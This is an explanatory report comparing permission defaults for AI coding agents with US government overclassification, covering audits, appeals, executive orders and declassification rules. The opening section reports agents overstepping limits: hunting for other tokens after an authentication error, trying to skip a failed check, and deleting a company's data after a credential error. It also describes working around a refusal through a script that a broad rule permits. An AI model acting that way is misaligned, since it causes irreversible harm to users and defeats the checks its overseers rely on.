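**A wrong refusal is the safer failure.** This argument is the weakest of the three for agents, because they often keep going when they meet an obstacle. Three of the incidents began that way. The search for other tokens followed an authentication error, the attempt to skip a check followed its failure, and the deletion at PocketOS followed a credential error. None of these obstacles was a refusal by a permission system, but an agent could react to a refusal in the same way.

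If the agent responds to a refusal by trying another unlisted action, default-deny blocks that too. The danger comes from alternatives that a broad rule already permits, such as using a Python script to do what the system just refused as a shell command. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a refusal, and Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

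If nobody is present, it ends the process instead. That can cause harm when the task is half done, as with the agent that cancels a hotel and keeps a non-refundable flight. A refusal can also block an action that would have limited damage, such as revoking a leaked token. A wrong refusal is usually still the safer error because the forbidden action doesn't happen, but the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave no longer applies.

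### The case for allowing unlisted actions

The main argument for default-allow is that most unmapped actions are harmless ones like running tests, formatting a file or checking a version number. To test auto mode, Anthropic drew 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, but had only 52 real examples of overeager actions. The two sets were collected separately, so they don't give a rate, but Anthropic explains that real examples are scarce because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to record it. Users also accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although some approve without reading.

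If harmful actions are that rare, refusing by default blocks a lot of useful work for each harmful action it stops. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse the harmful action is than losing that work. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and disrupted car rental companies for more than a day, so a low rate of harm is not enough to justify allowing unlisted actions.

Defenders of default-allow can also argue that a list of forbidden actions takes less work to maintain than a list of permitted ones, because dangerous actions fall into fairly few recognisable groups and a new harmless tool needs no new entry. Claude Code's auto mode has just over twenty block rules, which cover destroying data, weakening security, trusting outside code and bypassing review. A list of permitted actions needs reviewing whenever the work changes. NIST's software control explicitly requires that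 upkeep, and Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because users must configure each new capability.

A short list can also miss a lot, as Yang's 50 forbidden patterns did. Anthropic can use fewer rules because a second model interprets them and judges what a command would do, but running that model adds expense and introduces errors.

Allowing actions by default is easiest to justify when they can be reversed. Anthropic's auto mode lets project edits run without review because the user can inspect the changes through version control. UT Austin's slides similarly recommend letting an agent edit a working copy and run tests automatically, but requiring a person's approval before it sends an email or publishes grades. For the most destructive actions, such as deleting data, the slides call for two people or an emergency procedure.

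Companies can also make more actions reversible. Before the PocketOS incident, users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab says the 48-hour period now applies to both. An agent that made the same request today would still cause an outage, but the owner could undo the deletion without waiting for Railway to recover the data.

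Saltzer and Schroeder considered a related substitute for prevention: keeping a reliable record of every breach so that the owner could respond. They thought it worked poorly on computers because a skilled attacker could alter the record. An agent that makes an honest mistake is less of a threat to the record, but the owner can still undo its actions only if there is something to restore. A company that learns of a leak can replace an exposed token, but it can't make outsiders forget a confidential script they have read.

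## How much government information is overclassified?

Nobody has measured how much of the US government's classified information is overclassified. Auditors who read classified documents doubted the classification of 26% in one set and 36% in another, but neither set was typical. The better-known figures of 50 to 90% are officials' estimates. All of these figures are shares of classified documents, so none is a false positive rate.

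### What counts as overclassification

US officials classify information at three levels, depending on how much harm they could reasonably expect from its unauthorised release. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, describes the levels in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

| Level | Expected harm to national security |
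|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The official who first classifies the information must also be able to identify or describe the damage. The presidential order that sets these rules forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment.

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 did not define overclassification. It required inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, to check how well each agency followed classification rules, and they asked the oversight office for a definition. According to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, the office defined overclassification as classifying information that fails one or more of the order's standards. Officials have classified newspaper articles, which fail because the government doesn't own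 them, and embassy dinner menus, which fail because they have no bearing on national security.

This definition doesn't mention information marked at too high a level, such as Top Secret instead of Secret, though some officials include it in their estimates. It also leaves out information that meets the standards for classification but that the public needs. Aftergood points out that the order says officials "may" classify information but never requires them to. He would count the Justice Department's legal reviews of waterboarding as overclassified, because secrecy prevented the public from consenting to a major change in policy. An auditor can't find this kind of overclassification by checking documents against the rules.

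### Audits of what officials classified

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), GAO staff read 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and questioned the classification of 29, or 26%. Most often they doubted that all the information marked as classified met the standard for classification. In other documents, similar information had different markings, or the stated reason for classification didn't match the content.

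GAO then asked the offices to respond, and three did, covering 17 of the 29 documents. In 13 of those, GAO had questioned whether everything marked Confidential or Secret needed the marking. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth document should drop from Secret to Confidential. They therefore admitted errors in at least six of the 111 documents, or about 5%. The true number could be much higher, since no office answered for the other 12 of the 29 and the offices were judging their own work.

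GAO didn't draw a random sample, because nobody knows how many classified documents the Defense Department holds. GAO's 26% figure therefore can't be applied to the whole department.

The second audit followed complaints that records were disappearing from the open shelves of the National Archives. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) reports that the government had withdrawn at least 25,315 public records. Agencies believed that some contained secrets released without permission, and that others needed to be checked by another agency.

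The auditors sampled 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the information in the record clearly met the standard for staying classified. They called it inappropriate if none did, or if the agency had reclassified the record without following the proper procedure. They called it questionable if the case was unclear, for example because the agency's guide was too vague. Overall, 64% of withdrawals were appropriate, 12% questionable and 24% inappropriate, but the results varied widely between groups of records.

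| Records withdrawn | Number | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| By the CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| By the Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| By the CIA, after a researcher's collection appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
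| For the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The FEMA records inflate the 24%. FEMA had properly released all 134 in 1994, and the rules at the time prohibited reclassifying such records, so the auditors counted every one as inappropriate, even if its contents met the standard for secrecy. Without them, the inappropriate share falls to about 15%. The auditors also sampled a much larger fraction of the small groups of records than of the Air Force's records. Weighting each group by its size gives about 12% inappropriate and 17% questionable.

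On the other hand, the auditors set a low bar for "appropriate", since one sensitive detail was enough. In the group that followed the online collection, about 45% of the records that passed did so only because the list of recipients included a CIA official's name. The Kennedy Library's 98% is also hard to reconcile with what other agencies decided. Those agencies reviewed the first 405 records that the library had flagged and found that 319 could be released in full.

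The CIA's handling of the State Department files was the clearest case of excessive caution. After reviewing an initial set of records, the agency proposed to classify fewer than 1% in full and 68% in part, and to release the other 32%. It then withheld all of them, and about as many unclassified records, to hide which information it wanted to protect. Some records were withdrawn only because they contained the word "intelligence".

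William Leonard, who directed the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), was disappointed that trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. In the office's *ISOO Director's Message* (2006), he argued that the problems reflected the classification system as a whole. That may be true, but the audit's percentages don't measure how often new documents are misclassified. Agencies had singled out the audited records as possible mistakes, and many were about 50 years old, so deciding whether to keep them secret is different from marking a new intelligence report. The audit is also evidence that the government sometimes releases too much, because the 64% were records with sensitive information that it had put on open shelves.

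### Decisions on appeal

Anyone can ask an agency to declassify a particular document. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments and the National Archives. The panel often disagrees with the agency.

| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
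|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions, from 1996 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The first and last rows come from the Information Security Oversight Office. The middle two come from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

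Over its first 23 years, the panel overruled the agencies at least partly on three-quarters of the documents. That rate can't be applied to all classified documents, because requesters choose documents they think the government should release, and a few experienced people do much of the choosing. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes a small group of researchers who dominate the appeals. Between 2015 and 2019, the panel decided on 412 documents appealed by three people.

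Selection can also work in the other direction, because agencies release many documents before an appeal is necessary and only the harder cases reach the panel. *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (Lin, 2014) cites research by Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro showing that agencies released at least some material in 92% of cases where the public requested particular records.

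A reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong either. In fiscal 2024, for example, the panel released documents about US involvement in Laos in 1961. They may well have deserved protection then and lost their sensitivity long before the panel ruled. A release "in part" may also leave most of the document secret.

### Why a marking error is not overclassification

Besides its level, a classified document should show who classified it, which sources the classification came from and when the classification should end. Each paragraph also needs its own level. Several of the most alarming audit results are about these details.

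GAO checked 111 documents for overclassification and marking errors. It questioned the classification of 26% of them and found at least one marking error in 84%. A document can have either problem without the other. For example, a war plan with no declassification date is wrongly marked but correctly classified.

Two 2013 audits found similar problems with markings. Courthouse News reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found 357 marking errors in 141 documents but no sign of widespread misclassification. The Defense Department's inspector general found discrepancies in 70% of documents and errors in every email it reviewed. Aftergood's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes the Defense Department audit for examining how officials classify information instead of what they classify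 and why.

In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office inspected five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 documents. The most common problem was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. The 34% isn't directly comparable to GAO's 84% because the auditors examined different agencies and used different methods.

Marking errors can still contribute to overclassification. A document with a missing or wrong declassification date may stay secret too long, and a reviewer can't easily check whether the sources justify the classification if the document doesn't list them. GAO found faulty declassification instructions in 25% of the documents it reviewed and missing source details in 42%.

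### Where the 50 to 90% range comes from

Most of the familiar estimates come from 2004, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on excessive secrecy. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, said estimates of overclassification ranged from 10% to 90%. When he pressed Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, for a figure, she replied, "How about if I say 50-50?", according to Secrecy News' *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (2004).

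The National Security Archive (2005), a private research group that has filed tens of thousands of requests for government records, compiled that answer and several others in testimony to the same subcommittee.

| Who | When | Share overclassified | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney McDaniel, former executive secretary of the National Security Council | 1991 | 90% | Classification in general; only 10% protected legitimate secrets |
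| Steven Garfinkel, then head of the oversight office | By 1997 | 10% | Classification in general |
| Thomas Kean, chair of the 9/11 Commission | July 2004 | 75% | The classified material he had read |
| Carol Haave | August 2004 | 50% | Defense Department information, including levels that are too high |
| William Leonard, Garfinkel's successor | August 2004 | More than 50% | Classification in general |
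| William Crowell, former deputy director of the National Security Agency | August 2004 | 10–20% at first, 80–90% later | Mainly intelligence and technology |

None of these figures came with a count of documents, but they still have some value as evidence. Haave and Leonard were responsible for parts of the system and had little reason to exaggerate its failures, and Leonard's office inspected agencies across the government. Kean had read some of the most sensitive recent intelligence on terrorism, which one might expect to contain fewer needless secrets than routine files. But he had read it for an inquiry into failures to share information, and his figure of three-quarters was an impression.

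Crowell's answer may explain part of the disagreement. If officials classify most information correctly but keep it classified after the danger has passed, a study of new documents will find far less overclassification than a study of old ones.

The usual range also leaves out the lowest estimate. Thomas Blanton's testimony mentions Garfinkel's 10%, but the one-page list of estimates he presented with it (Blanton 2005, in *Rising Tide of Secrecy*) does not. The percentages on the list run from Haave's 50% to McDaniel's 90%. Blanton put his own estimate near the top of the range.

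### Why 50% overclassified can mean a 0.5% false positive rate

The overclassified share is the percentage of classified documents that should be open. Even an accurate estimate of it wouldn't show how often officials classify harmless information. The false positive rate measures that, because it counts wrongly classified documents as a percentage of all documents that should be open.

Suppose a government produces 1,000,000 documents and classifies 10,000 of them. Half of the classified documents don't need protection, and every document that does need protection is classified.

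- 5,000 documents need protection, and officials classify all of them, so the catch rate is 100%.
- 995,000 documents should be open, and officials classify 5,000 of them.
- The overclassified share is 5,000 out of 10,000, or 50%.
- The false positive rate is 5,000 out of 995,000, or about 0.5%.

More generally, if officials classify *C* of *N* documents, miss nothing, and overclassify a share *s* of what they classify, then:

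false positive rate = *sC* / (*N* − (1 − *s*)*C*)

If 10,000 of a million documents are classified, the officials' disagreement changes the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. The rate would be about 0.1% with Garfinkel's overclassification estimate of 10% and about 0.9% with McDaniel's 90%.

The proportion of documents that officials classify makes a much bigger difference. Suppose an intelligence office writes 1,000 reports and classifies 900 of them, half needlessly. The overclassified share is still 50%, but the office has classified 450 of the 550 reports that should be open, a false positive rate of 82%. An estimate of 50% could therefore describe a system that rarely restricts harmless documents or one that restricts most of them.

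Calculating the actual rate would require knowing how many documents officials could have classified but left open. The government also lacks a reliable figure for the documents it did classify. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the last government-wide count of classification decisions is for 2017, and the oversight office stopped publishing them because the agencies' data was so poor.

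The same confusion can arise with AI agents. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, like the overclassified share, is a percentage of the cases that the system stopped. It leaves out harmless actions that ran without a prompt, so it doesn't show the false positive rate, which is the percentage of all harmless actions that the system stopped. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and the system stops 93 of them, along with seven other actions that the user rightly rejects, the approval rate is 93% but the false positive rate is under 1%.

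### What harm overclassification does

The best-known finding on the harm from overclassification comes from the 9/11 Commission. According to Lin, the commission concluded that overclassification threatens national security by inhibiting information sharing within the federal government and with state and local agencies. Agencies can't act on warnings their staff aren't cleared to read. Congress cited this finding when it passed the 2010 act.

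The Commission found that intelligence agencies' hoarding of information contributed to the attacks, but overclassification is only one reason agencies hoard. An agency can also withhold a correctly classified document from people with the clearance to read it, and classifying fewer documents would not necessarily prevent that.

The National Security Archive makes the stronger claim that publicity could have prevented the attacks. Ramzi Binalshibh, who handled the hijackers' money, told interrogators that the plot's leaders would have called it off if they had known of the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspected plotter, at a flight school in Minnesota. Binalshibh was guessing about what other people would have done. Moussaoui was arrested on immigration charges, so it isn't clear that overclassification kept the arrest out of the news.

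The problem with sharing seems to have continued after the reforms. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a November 2025 panel discussion on how overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The board, which advises the president and Congress on secrecy, is also still trying to get some of the 9/11 Commission's records released, as the Commission wanted. They include a 7,000-word summary of what presidents were told about al-Qaeda in briefings before the attacks.

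Too much secrecy can also make real secrets harder to protect. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who were responsible for two of the largest leaks in the Defense Department's history, both said the government had wrongly withheld the information they released. Aftergood faults the department's inspector general for not examining whether overclassification encourages leaks. Manning's and Snowden's explanations make the link plausible, but they don't show that either would have kept quiet if the government had classified less.

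Restrictions can harm security more directly. The Information Security Oversight Office warned in its 2006 audit that withdrawing a public record could increase the damage by drawing attention to it, especially if someone had already published it elsewhere. A 1977 CIA study found that the agency's many separate categories of restricted information seemed to "diminish rather than enhance security" and recommended replacing them with one.

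Many mistakes probably do little harm. Aftergood's example is a weapon component marked Top Secret instead of Secret, which may not matter at all. The public loses little if the government hides General Pinochet's taste for scotch and pisco sours, one of the secrets the National Security Archive has collected. A percentage of overclassified documents counts a trivial secret the same as a warning that never reaches the police.

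There is no reliable estimate of the financial cost either. Agencies reported spending more than $6.5 billion on classification in fiscal 2003, not counting the CIA, but that figure includes the cost of protecting information that needed protection. Leonard told the 2004 hearing that misclassification costs the Defense Department millions of dollars in avoidable administration, according to GAO. The reported totals are also doubtful. The amount that agencies reported spending on security clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. The oversight office doesn't know whether earlier drops reflected real savings or different accounting.

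## Did changing the rule for doubtful cases change how much was classified?

Changing the rule probably had little effect on how much was classified. In 1978, Jimmy Carter told officials what to do when they were unsure whether information needed to be secret. Reagan, Clinton and George W. Bush each altered or removed that instruction, and Barack Obama restored Clinton's version. The yearly counts of classification decisions did not change consistently after these revisions, but the counts are unreliable enough to hide a moderate effect. A different default, for how long information stays secret when nobody sets a date, seems to have made a bigger difference.

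### What each order told officials to do

Presidents set most classification rules by executive order, which a successor can replace without asking Congress. In *Executive Order 12065*, Carter (1978) wrote that if officials had "reasonable doubt" about whether to classify something, "the information should not be classified". If they were unsure only about the level, they were to choose the less restrictive one.

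Ronald Reagan reversed this in 1982. *Executive Order 12356*, as reproduced by the University of Oregon, said that doubtful information "shall be safeguarded as if it were classified" until an official with classification authority decided, which had to happen within 30 days. If the doubt was about the level, the higher level applied in the meantime. The equivalent default for an AI agent would be to ask a person first, since nobody could release the information until an official had ruled on it.

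Bill Clinton reversed the rule again. The White House's *Executive Order 12958* (1995) says that information "shall not be classified" if there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy, and that if the level is in doubt, the lower one applies. *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009), a report for Congress, points out that the order never defines "significant". The word presumably requires stronger doubt than Carter's "reasonable" did, so mild doubts would be left to the official's judgment.

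The White House's *Executive Order 13292* (2003), which George W. Bush signed, dropped both of Clinton's sentences about doubt and put nothing in their place. Obama (2009) restored both in Clinton's words in *Executive Order 13526*, which appears to still be in force. In April 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office still named it in *ISOO Reports* as the order on which the office reports.

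The open versions of the rule apply only to officials with authority to classify. Under Carter, Clinton, Bush and Obama, other employees who produced information they believed needed classifying had to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which had 30 days to decide. Most government staff were therefore told to be cautious even when the president's stated policy favoured openness.

### The counts beside the rules

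The oversight office counts both original and derivative decisions. In an original decision, an authorised official rules for the first time that a piece of information is secret. In a derivative decision, someone marks a new document secret because it draws on classified information.

The table shows the years around each rule change and the main changes in counting. The figures up to 1992 come from GAO's *Classified Information* (1993), and those from 1998 onwards come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. Figures for the years between come from the office's annual reports, including the *FY 1993 Report to the President*, the *Fiscal Year 1995 Report to the President* and the *Fiscal Year 1996 Report to the President*. A fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

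| Fiscal year | Rule for doubtful information | Original decisions (thousands) | Derivative decisions (millions) | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Treat as secret | 831 | 21.5 | |
| 1986 | Treat as secret | 1,221 | 9.5 | Defense Department revises its sampling |
| 1988 | Treat as secret | 2,509 | 7.9 | |
| 1989 | Treat as secret | 502 | 6.3 | Navy corrects its counting |
| 1992 | Treat as secret | 481 | 5.9 | Soviet Union breaks up |
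| 1993 | Treat as secret | 246 | 6.2 | |
| 1995 | Treat as secret | 168 | 3.4 | |
| 1996 | Leave open | 105 | 5.7 | First year of Clinton's order |
| 1998 | Leave open | 137 | 7.2 | |
| 1999 | Leave open | 170 | 7.9 | |
| 2000 | Leave open | 221 | 22.7 | |
| 2001 | Leave open | 261 | 20.9 | September 11 attacks, in the last month |
| 2002 | Leave open | 217 | 23.5 | |
| 2003 | Removed in March | 234 | 14.0 | Iraq war begins |
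| 2004 | None | 351 | 15.3 | |
| 2005 | None | 259 | 13.9 | |
| 2008 | None | 204 | 23.2 | |
| 2009 | None | 183 | 54.7 | Agencies start to include electronic records |
| 2010 | Restored during the year | 225 | 76.6 | |
| 2011 | Leave open | 127 | 92.1 | |
| 2012 | Leave open | 73 | 95.2 | |
| 2014 | Leave open | 47 | 77.5 | |
| 2017 | Leave open | 59 | 49.4 | Last published count |

Carter's order can't be tested this way because there are no earlier figures to compare. According to the National Coalition for History, the oversight office's first report covered fiscal 1979, and Carter's order had taken effect in December 1978.

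The number of original classification decisions fell under Reagan's stricter rule, which should have increased it. An announcement kept by the Reagan Library (1984) puts the drop in the order's first full year at almost 200,000, or 18%, compared with any of the three years before. The administration was praising its own policy, and the number of people with authority to classify was also falling. The count may also have left out some of the extra caution. If an official protected a document for 30 days and then decided not to classify it, that restriction didn't add to the count.

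Later in the decade, the number of original classification decisions changed sharply for reasons unrelated to the rule. It tripled between 1985 and 1988, then fell by 80% in 1989, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1989 Report to the President*. The office believes the 1989 figures reflect the Navy's efforts to fix serious deficiencies in how it sampled and reported its decisions.

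Original decisions fell by 37% in the first year of **Clinton's rule**, but they were already falling under Reagan's. They fell by 49% in 1993, then by 17% in 1994, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1994 Report to the President* (1995), and by 18% in 1995. The end of the Cold War is a likely cause, and GAO partly attributed an earlier fall, in 1992, to "geopolitical changes". In the second year of Clinton's rule, original decisions rose by 51%, according to the office's *FY 1997 Report to the President*. By 2001 officials were making more of them under Clinton's open rule than they had in 1993 under Reagan's cautious one.

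The September 11 attacks don't explain that rise, because they happened less than three weeks before fiscal 2001 ended. Original decisions fell by 17% in fiscal 2002, the first full fiscal year after the attacks.

**Bush's removal of the clause** preceded a sharp increase in original decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President* for fiscal 2004 gives 351,150, 50% more than the year before. But by 2008 the count was below its 2002 level, although the clause was still missing. The Iraq war, which began five days before Bush signed the order, could explain the temporary increase at least as well as the clause's removal. Bush also widened the categories of information that officials could classify, so even a lasting increase would have been hard to attribute to the removal.

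**After Obama restored the clause**, original decisions fell 79%, from 225,000 in 2010 to 47,000 in 2014. This was the largest proportional fall after any change in the rule, and it is the best evidence that the rule matters. But the same order also required agencies to add original decisions promptly to their classification guides, which list what staff must treat as secret. Classifying a document by following a guide counts as a derivative decision, so agencies had another reason to report fewer original ones. The number of officials authorized to make original decisions had also dropped from 4,109 to 2,557 in 2009, before Obama signed the order.

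Original decisions therefore moved in the expected direction after three of the four changes. This is less persuasive because they also changed sharply in years when the rule stayed the same, falling by 80% in one, falling by 49% in another and rising by 51% in a third. Swings of that size could hide an effect of 10 or 20%. The derivative counts are even weaker evidence that the rule had an effect, since they rose by two-thirds in the first year of Clinton's order, when they should have fallen.

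### How reliable the counts are

Many of these exact-looking numbers are projections from small samples. *Letter to Steven Garfinkel from Harry E. Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1982) explains that the CIA produced its figures for the ten months to July 1982 by counting its classification decisions for seven days and projecting the result. An unusually busy or quiet week would have distorted the figures for the whole period.

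Totals have also changed after publication. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President* for fiscal 2001 gave 32.8 million derivative decisions, but the office's 2017 table gives 20.9 million for the same year. The difference of 11.9 million is larger than the total for any year of the 1990s.

Another break in the count came in fiscal 2009, when the office began asking agencies to estimate everything they classify, electronically as well as on paper. The derivative count more than doubled that year, from 23.2 million to 54.7 million. Staff may well have been classifying more as they wrote more emails and shared more files, but the count combines any such increase with the effect of the wider definition.

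In 2016 the State Department's inspector general checked how the department calculated its numbers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that nobody had validated the estimates and that the survey left out documents from the Office of the Secretary, the department's most senior office. The inspector general concluded that the totals would not accurately represent all of the department's decisions.

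William Cira, then acting director of the oversight office, was neither surprised nor very troubled. He said that an actual count was not feasible, that agencies rarely had statisticians to help them, and that they had at least used the same method for a long time. That last point is a reasonable defence for some purposes. If the State Department leaves out the same office every year, its total is too low but can still show whether classification is rising or falling. The defence is weaker for the government-wide series, which has clear breaks in 1986, 1989 and 2009.

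Counts of original decisions are more reliable than derivative figures because fewer people make original decisions and, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, agencies track them more closely. The derivative figures are estimates that the office has found increasingly hard to verify. The office stopped publishing both after fiscal 2017. In its *ISOO Security Classification Update FY18*, the office's director said that improving data collection would take several years.

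Document reviews come closer than counts to measuring unnecessary secrecy, because even perfect counts would show only the total amount. In its 1993 report, written while Reagan's cautious rule was in force, GAO found that 4% of the documents it examined were unnecessarily classified and questioned another 12.5%. In its 2006 audit, when there was no rule for doubtful cases, GAO questioned 26%. The two audits covered different offices and neither used a representative sample, so the lower share under the cautious rule, though the opposite of what one might expect, is little evidence of the rule's effect.

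### Why the clause may matter little

One reason is that the clause governs only original decisions. Price (2015), in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*, gives 46,800 original decisions for fiscal 2014 and 77,515,636 derivative ones, or about 1,650 derivative decisions for each original. Under Obama's order, people who make derivative decisions must "observe and respect original classification decisions". An employee who summarises a secret report must carry its marking forward, even if they doubt the report needed it.

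This comparison understates the clause's possible effect. One original decision can lead to thousands of derivative ones, particularly if it goes into a guide that a whole agency uses. If the clause had stopped an official from adding one doubtful entry to such a guide, it could have kept many documents unclassified. Nobody has traced original decisions to the derivative ones that followed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

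The clause also depends on officials noticing their own doubt and admitting it. GAO found that individual classifiers did not fully know the criteria for classifying information and relied on experience and judgment instead. An official who classifies a type of document out of habit feels no doubt, so the clause never applies. The clause is also hard to enforce. Neither Clinton's nor Obama's version creates rights that a court could review, so a person who wants a document can't win a lawsuit by showing that the official was unsure.

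An agent's permission system doesn't have this weakness, because the software applies its default however confident anyone feels. So the doubt clause's weak record is poor evidence that defaults for agents would have little effect. It is better evidence about prompts that tell a model to be careful when unsure, since those also work only if the model recognises that it is unsure.

### How long a secret lasts when nobody sets a date

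The same orders contain a second default, which works more like a default setting in software. It sets when secrecy ends if the classifying official can't name a date.

Carter required a declassification date no more than six years away. Only agency heads and officials with Top Secret authority could set a longer period, normally up to 20 years, and he told them to do so "sparingly". But according to GAO, officials used the six-year limit less than 10% of the time and extended secrecy to 20 years about two-thirds of the time. In most other cases they promised a review after six years, an option the order didn't specifically authorise.

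Reagan's order dropped the limit and kept information secret "as long as required by national security considerations". Officials set a declassification date only if they could determine one. Otherwise they marked the document "Originating Agency's Determination Required", which kept it secret until someone at the agency reviewed it.

Surprisingly, officials in fiscal 1983 marked documents for automatic declassification at 3.5 times the rate under Carter's order, according to the Reagan Library's announcement. Given how rarely they had used the six-year limit, probably about a third of new secrets had an end date. Officials may have been more willing to set a date when they could choose a realistic one.

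Over the following years the indefinite marking became routine, and by the early 1990s officials were setting an end date for only about 7% of original classification decisions, although part of the decline reflects the Defense Department's new sampling method. GAO found the indefinite marking on documents about travel plans and personnel appointments as often as on those about intelligence or military exercises. The oversight office blamed convenience and excessive caution, and noted that nobody was penalised for misusing the marking. Staff at the State and Defense Departments told GAO that the marking was also common because many of their computers filled it in by default.

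Some of these markings were justified. The oversight office thought officials could have set a date for only 10 to 18% of original decisions. But the indefinite markings left a lot of work for later. By October 1992 the National Archives had more than 304 million pages waiting for review, and had to treat the whole collection as classified even though it estimated that only about 10% was.

Clinton's order replaced the indefinite marking with a ten-year limit. To keep a secret longer, an official had to place it in one of eight exempt categories, such as information that would reveal an intelligence source. Bush and Obama kept the ten-year default but let officials choose up to 25 years without using those categories.

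| Order | Limit if the official sets no earlier date | How often officials set a limited period |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1978 | Six years | Under 10% of the time |
| Reagan, 1982 | None | Perhaps a third at first, about 7% by the early 1990s |
| Clinton, 1995 | Ten years | About half in the first year |
| Bush, 2003, and Obama, 2009 | Ten years, or up to 25 if the official chooses | Between 15% and 74%, depending on the year |

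The last column shows the six-year limit for Carter, any end date for Reagan, and a limit of ten years or less for the later presidents, so the measures differ slightly. The increase after 1995 is still striking, because a limit of ten years or less is stricter than an end date of any length. The increase is also much larger than any change that followed the revisions to the doubt clause.

Clinton's rule probably worked better because it made officials do extra work to keep information secret for longer. Under Reagan's order, an official could keep information secret forever by leaving a standard phrase in place, and had to think about the future to do anything else. Under Clinton's, information stayed secret for ten years unless the official found a category that allowed more. The difference between Carter's and Clinton's results suggests that the length of the limit matters too. The oversight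 office believed that Carter's six-year limit was releasing information that clearly needed longer protection, and officials avoided that limit nine times out of ten.

The ten-year default didn't control what officials did. Officials used it in 30% of original decisions in 2016 and 66% in 2017, although the order hadn't changed. The oversight office suggested that agencies were trying to save on storage and security.

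Officials can also restore caution at a later stage. Before 1995, according to *Can We Finally See Those Records* (2013), most classified records from the Second World War onwards stayed secret indefinitely. Under Clinton's 1995 order, historically valuable records would become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency claimed an exemption. Agencies therefore reviewed the records before the deadline. In fiscal 2017 they reviewed 83 million pages under this programme and released 55% of them. The oversight office blamed the agencies' guidance, which reviewers had mostly applied correctly, for being too averse to risk.

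### Nuclear information: secret from the start

The strictest default in American secrecy comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 rather than an executive order. Carter's order made an exception for the act, and later presidents have also left its separate system in place. The act defines "Restricted Data" as information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. People call this information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, without any official deciding that its release would do damage.

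Nuclear information is secret until the government finds that publishing it would pose no undue risk to the country's defence and security, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official acts to make it so. The law on nuclear information has no clause for doubtful cases and no automatic end date for secrecy. But it requires the government to keep reviewing what it can release, and the government has declassified a great deal this way, including much of the science behind civilian nuclear power.

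The default can apply to information that the government never had. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced together his explanation from public sources and interviews. The government still argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and a federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so the courts never settled whether the law can make a private citizen's own conclusions secret.

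## Why do restrictive labels spread, and do they spread in agent systems?

Classification creep, the gradual spread of restrictive labels in government, happens mainly because officials rarely suffer for applying a label needlessly, while removing one takes a lot of work. Another of its causes also exists in agent systems, though so far mostly in research designs, because new data can inherit the strictest label of its sources. In the coding agents people use every day, the best figures suggest the opposite problem, permission creep, in which users gradually widen what the agent may do without review.

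### Officials are punished for leaks, not for needless secrecy

In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), Goitein and Shapiro blame overclassification on lopsided incentives, a problem official inquiries have described since the 1950s. The Coolidge Committee, which studied the Defense Department in 1956, found that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely for protecting too much. Two years later, a House subcommittee couldn't find one official disciplined for classifying something that should have been public. The CIA's internal study *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976) found a few reprimands for repeated abuse, but they had little effect.

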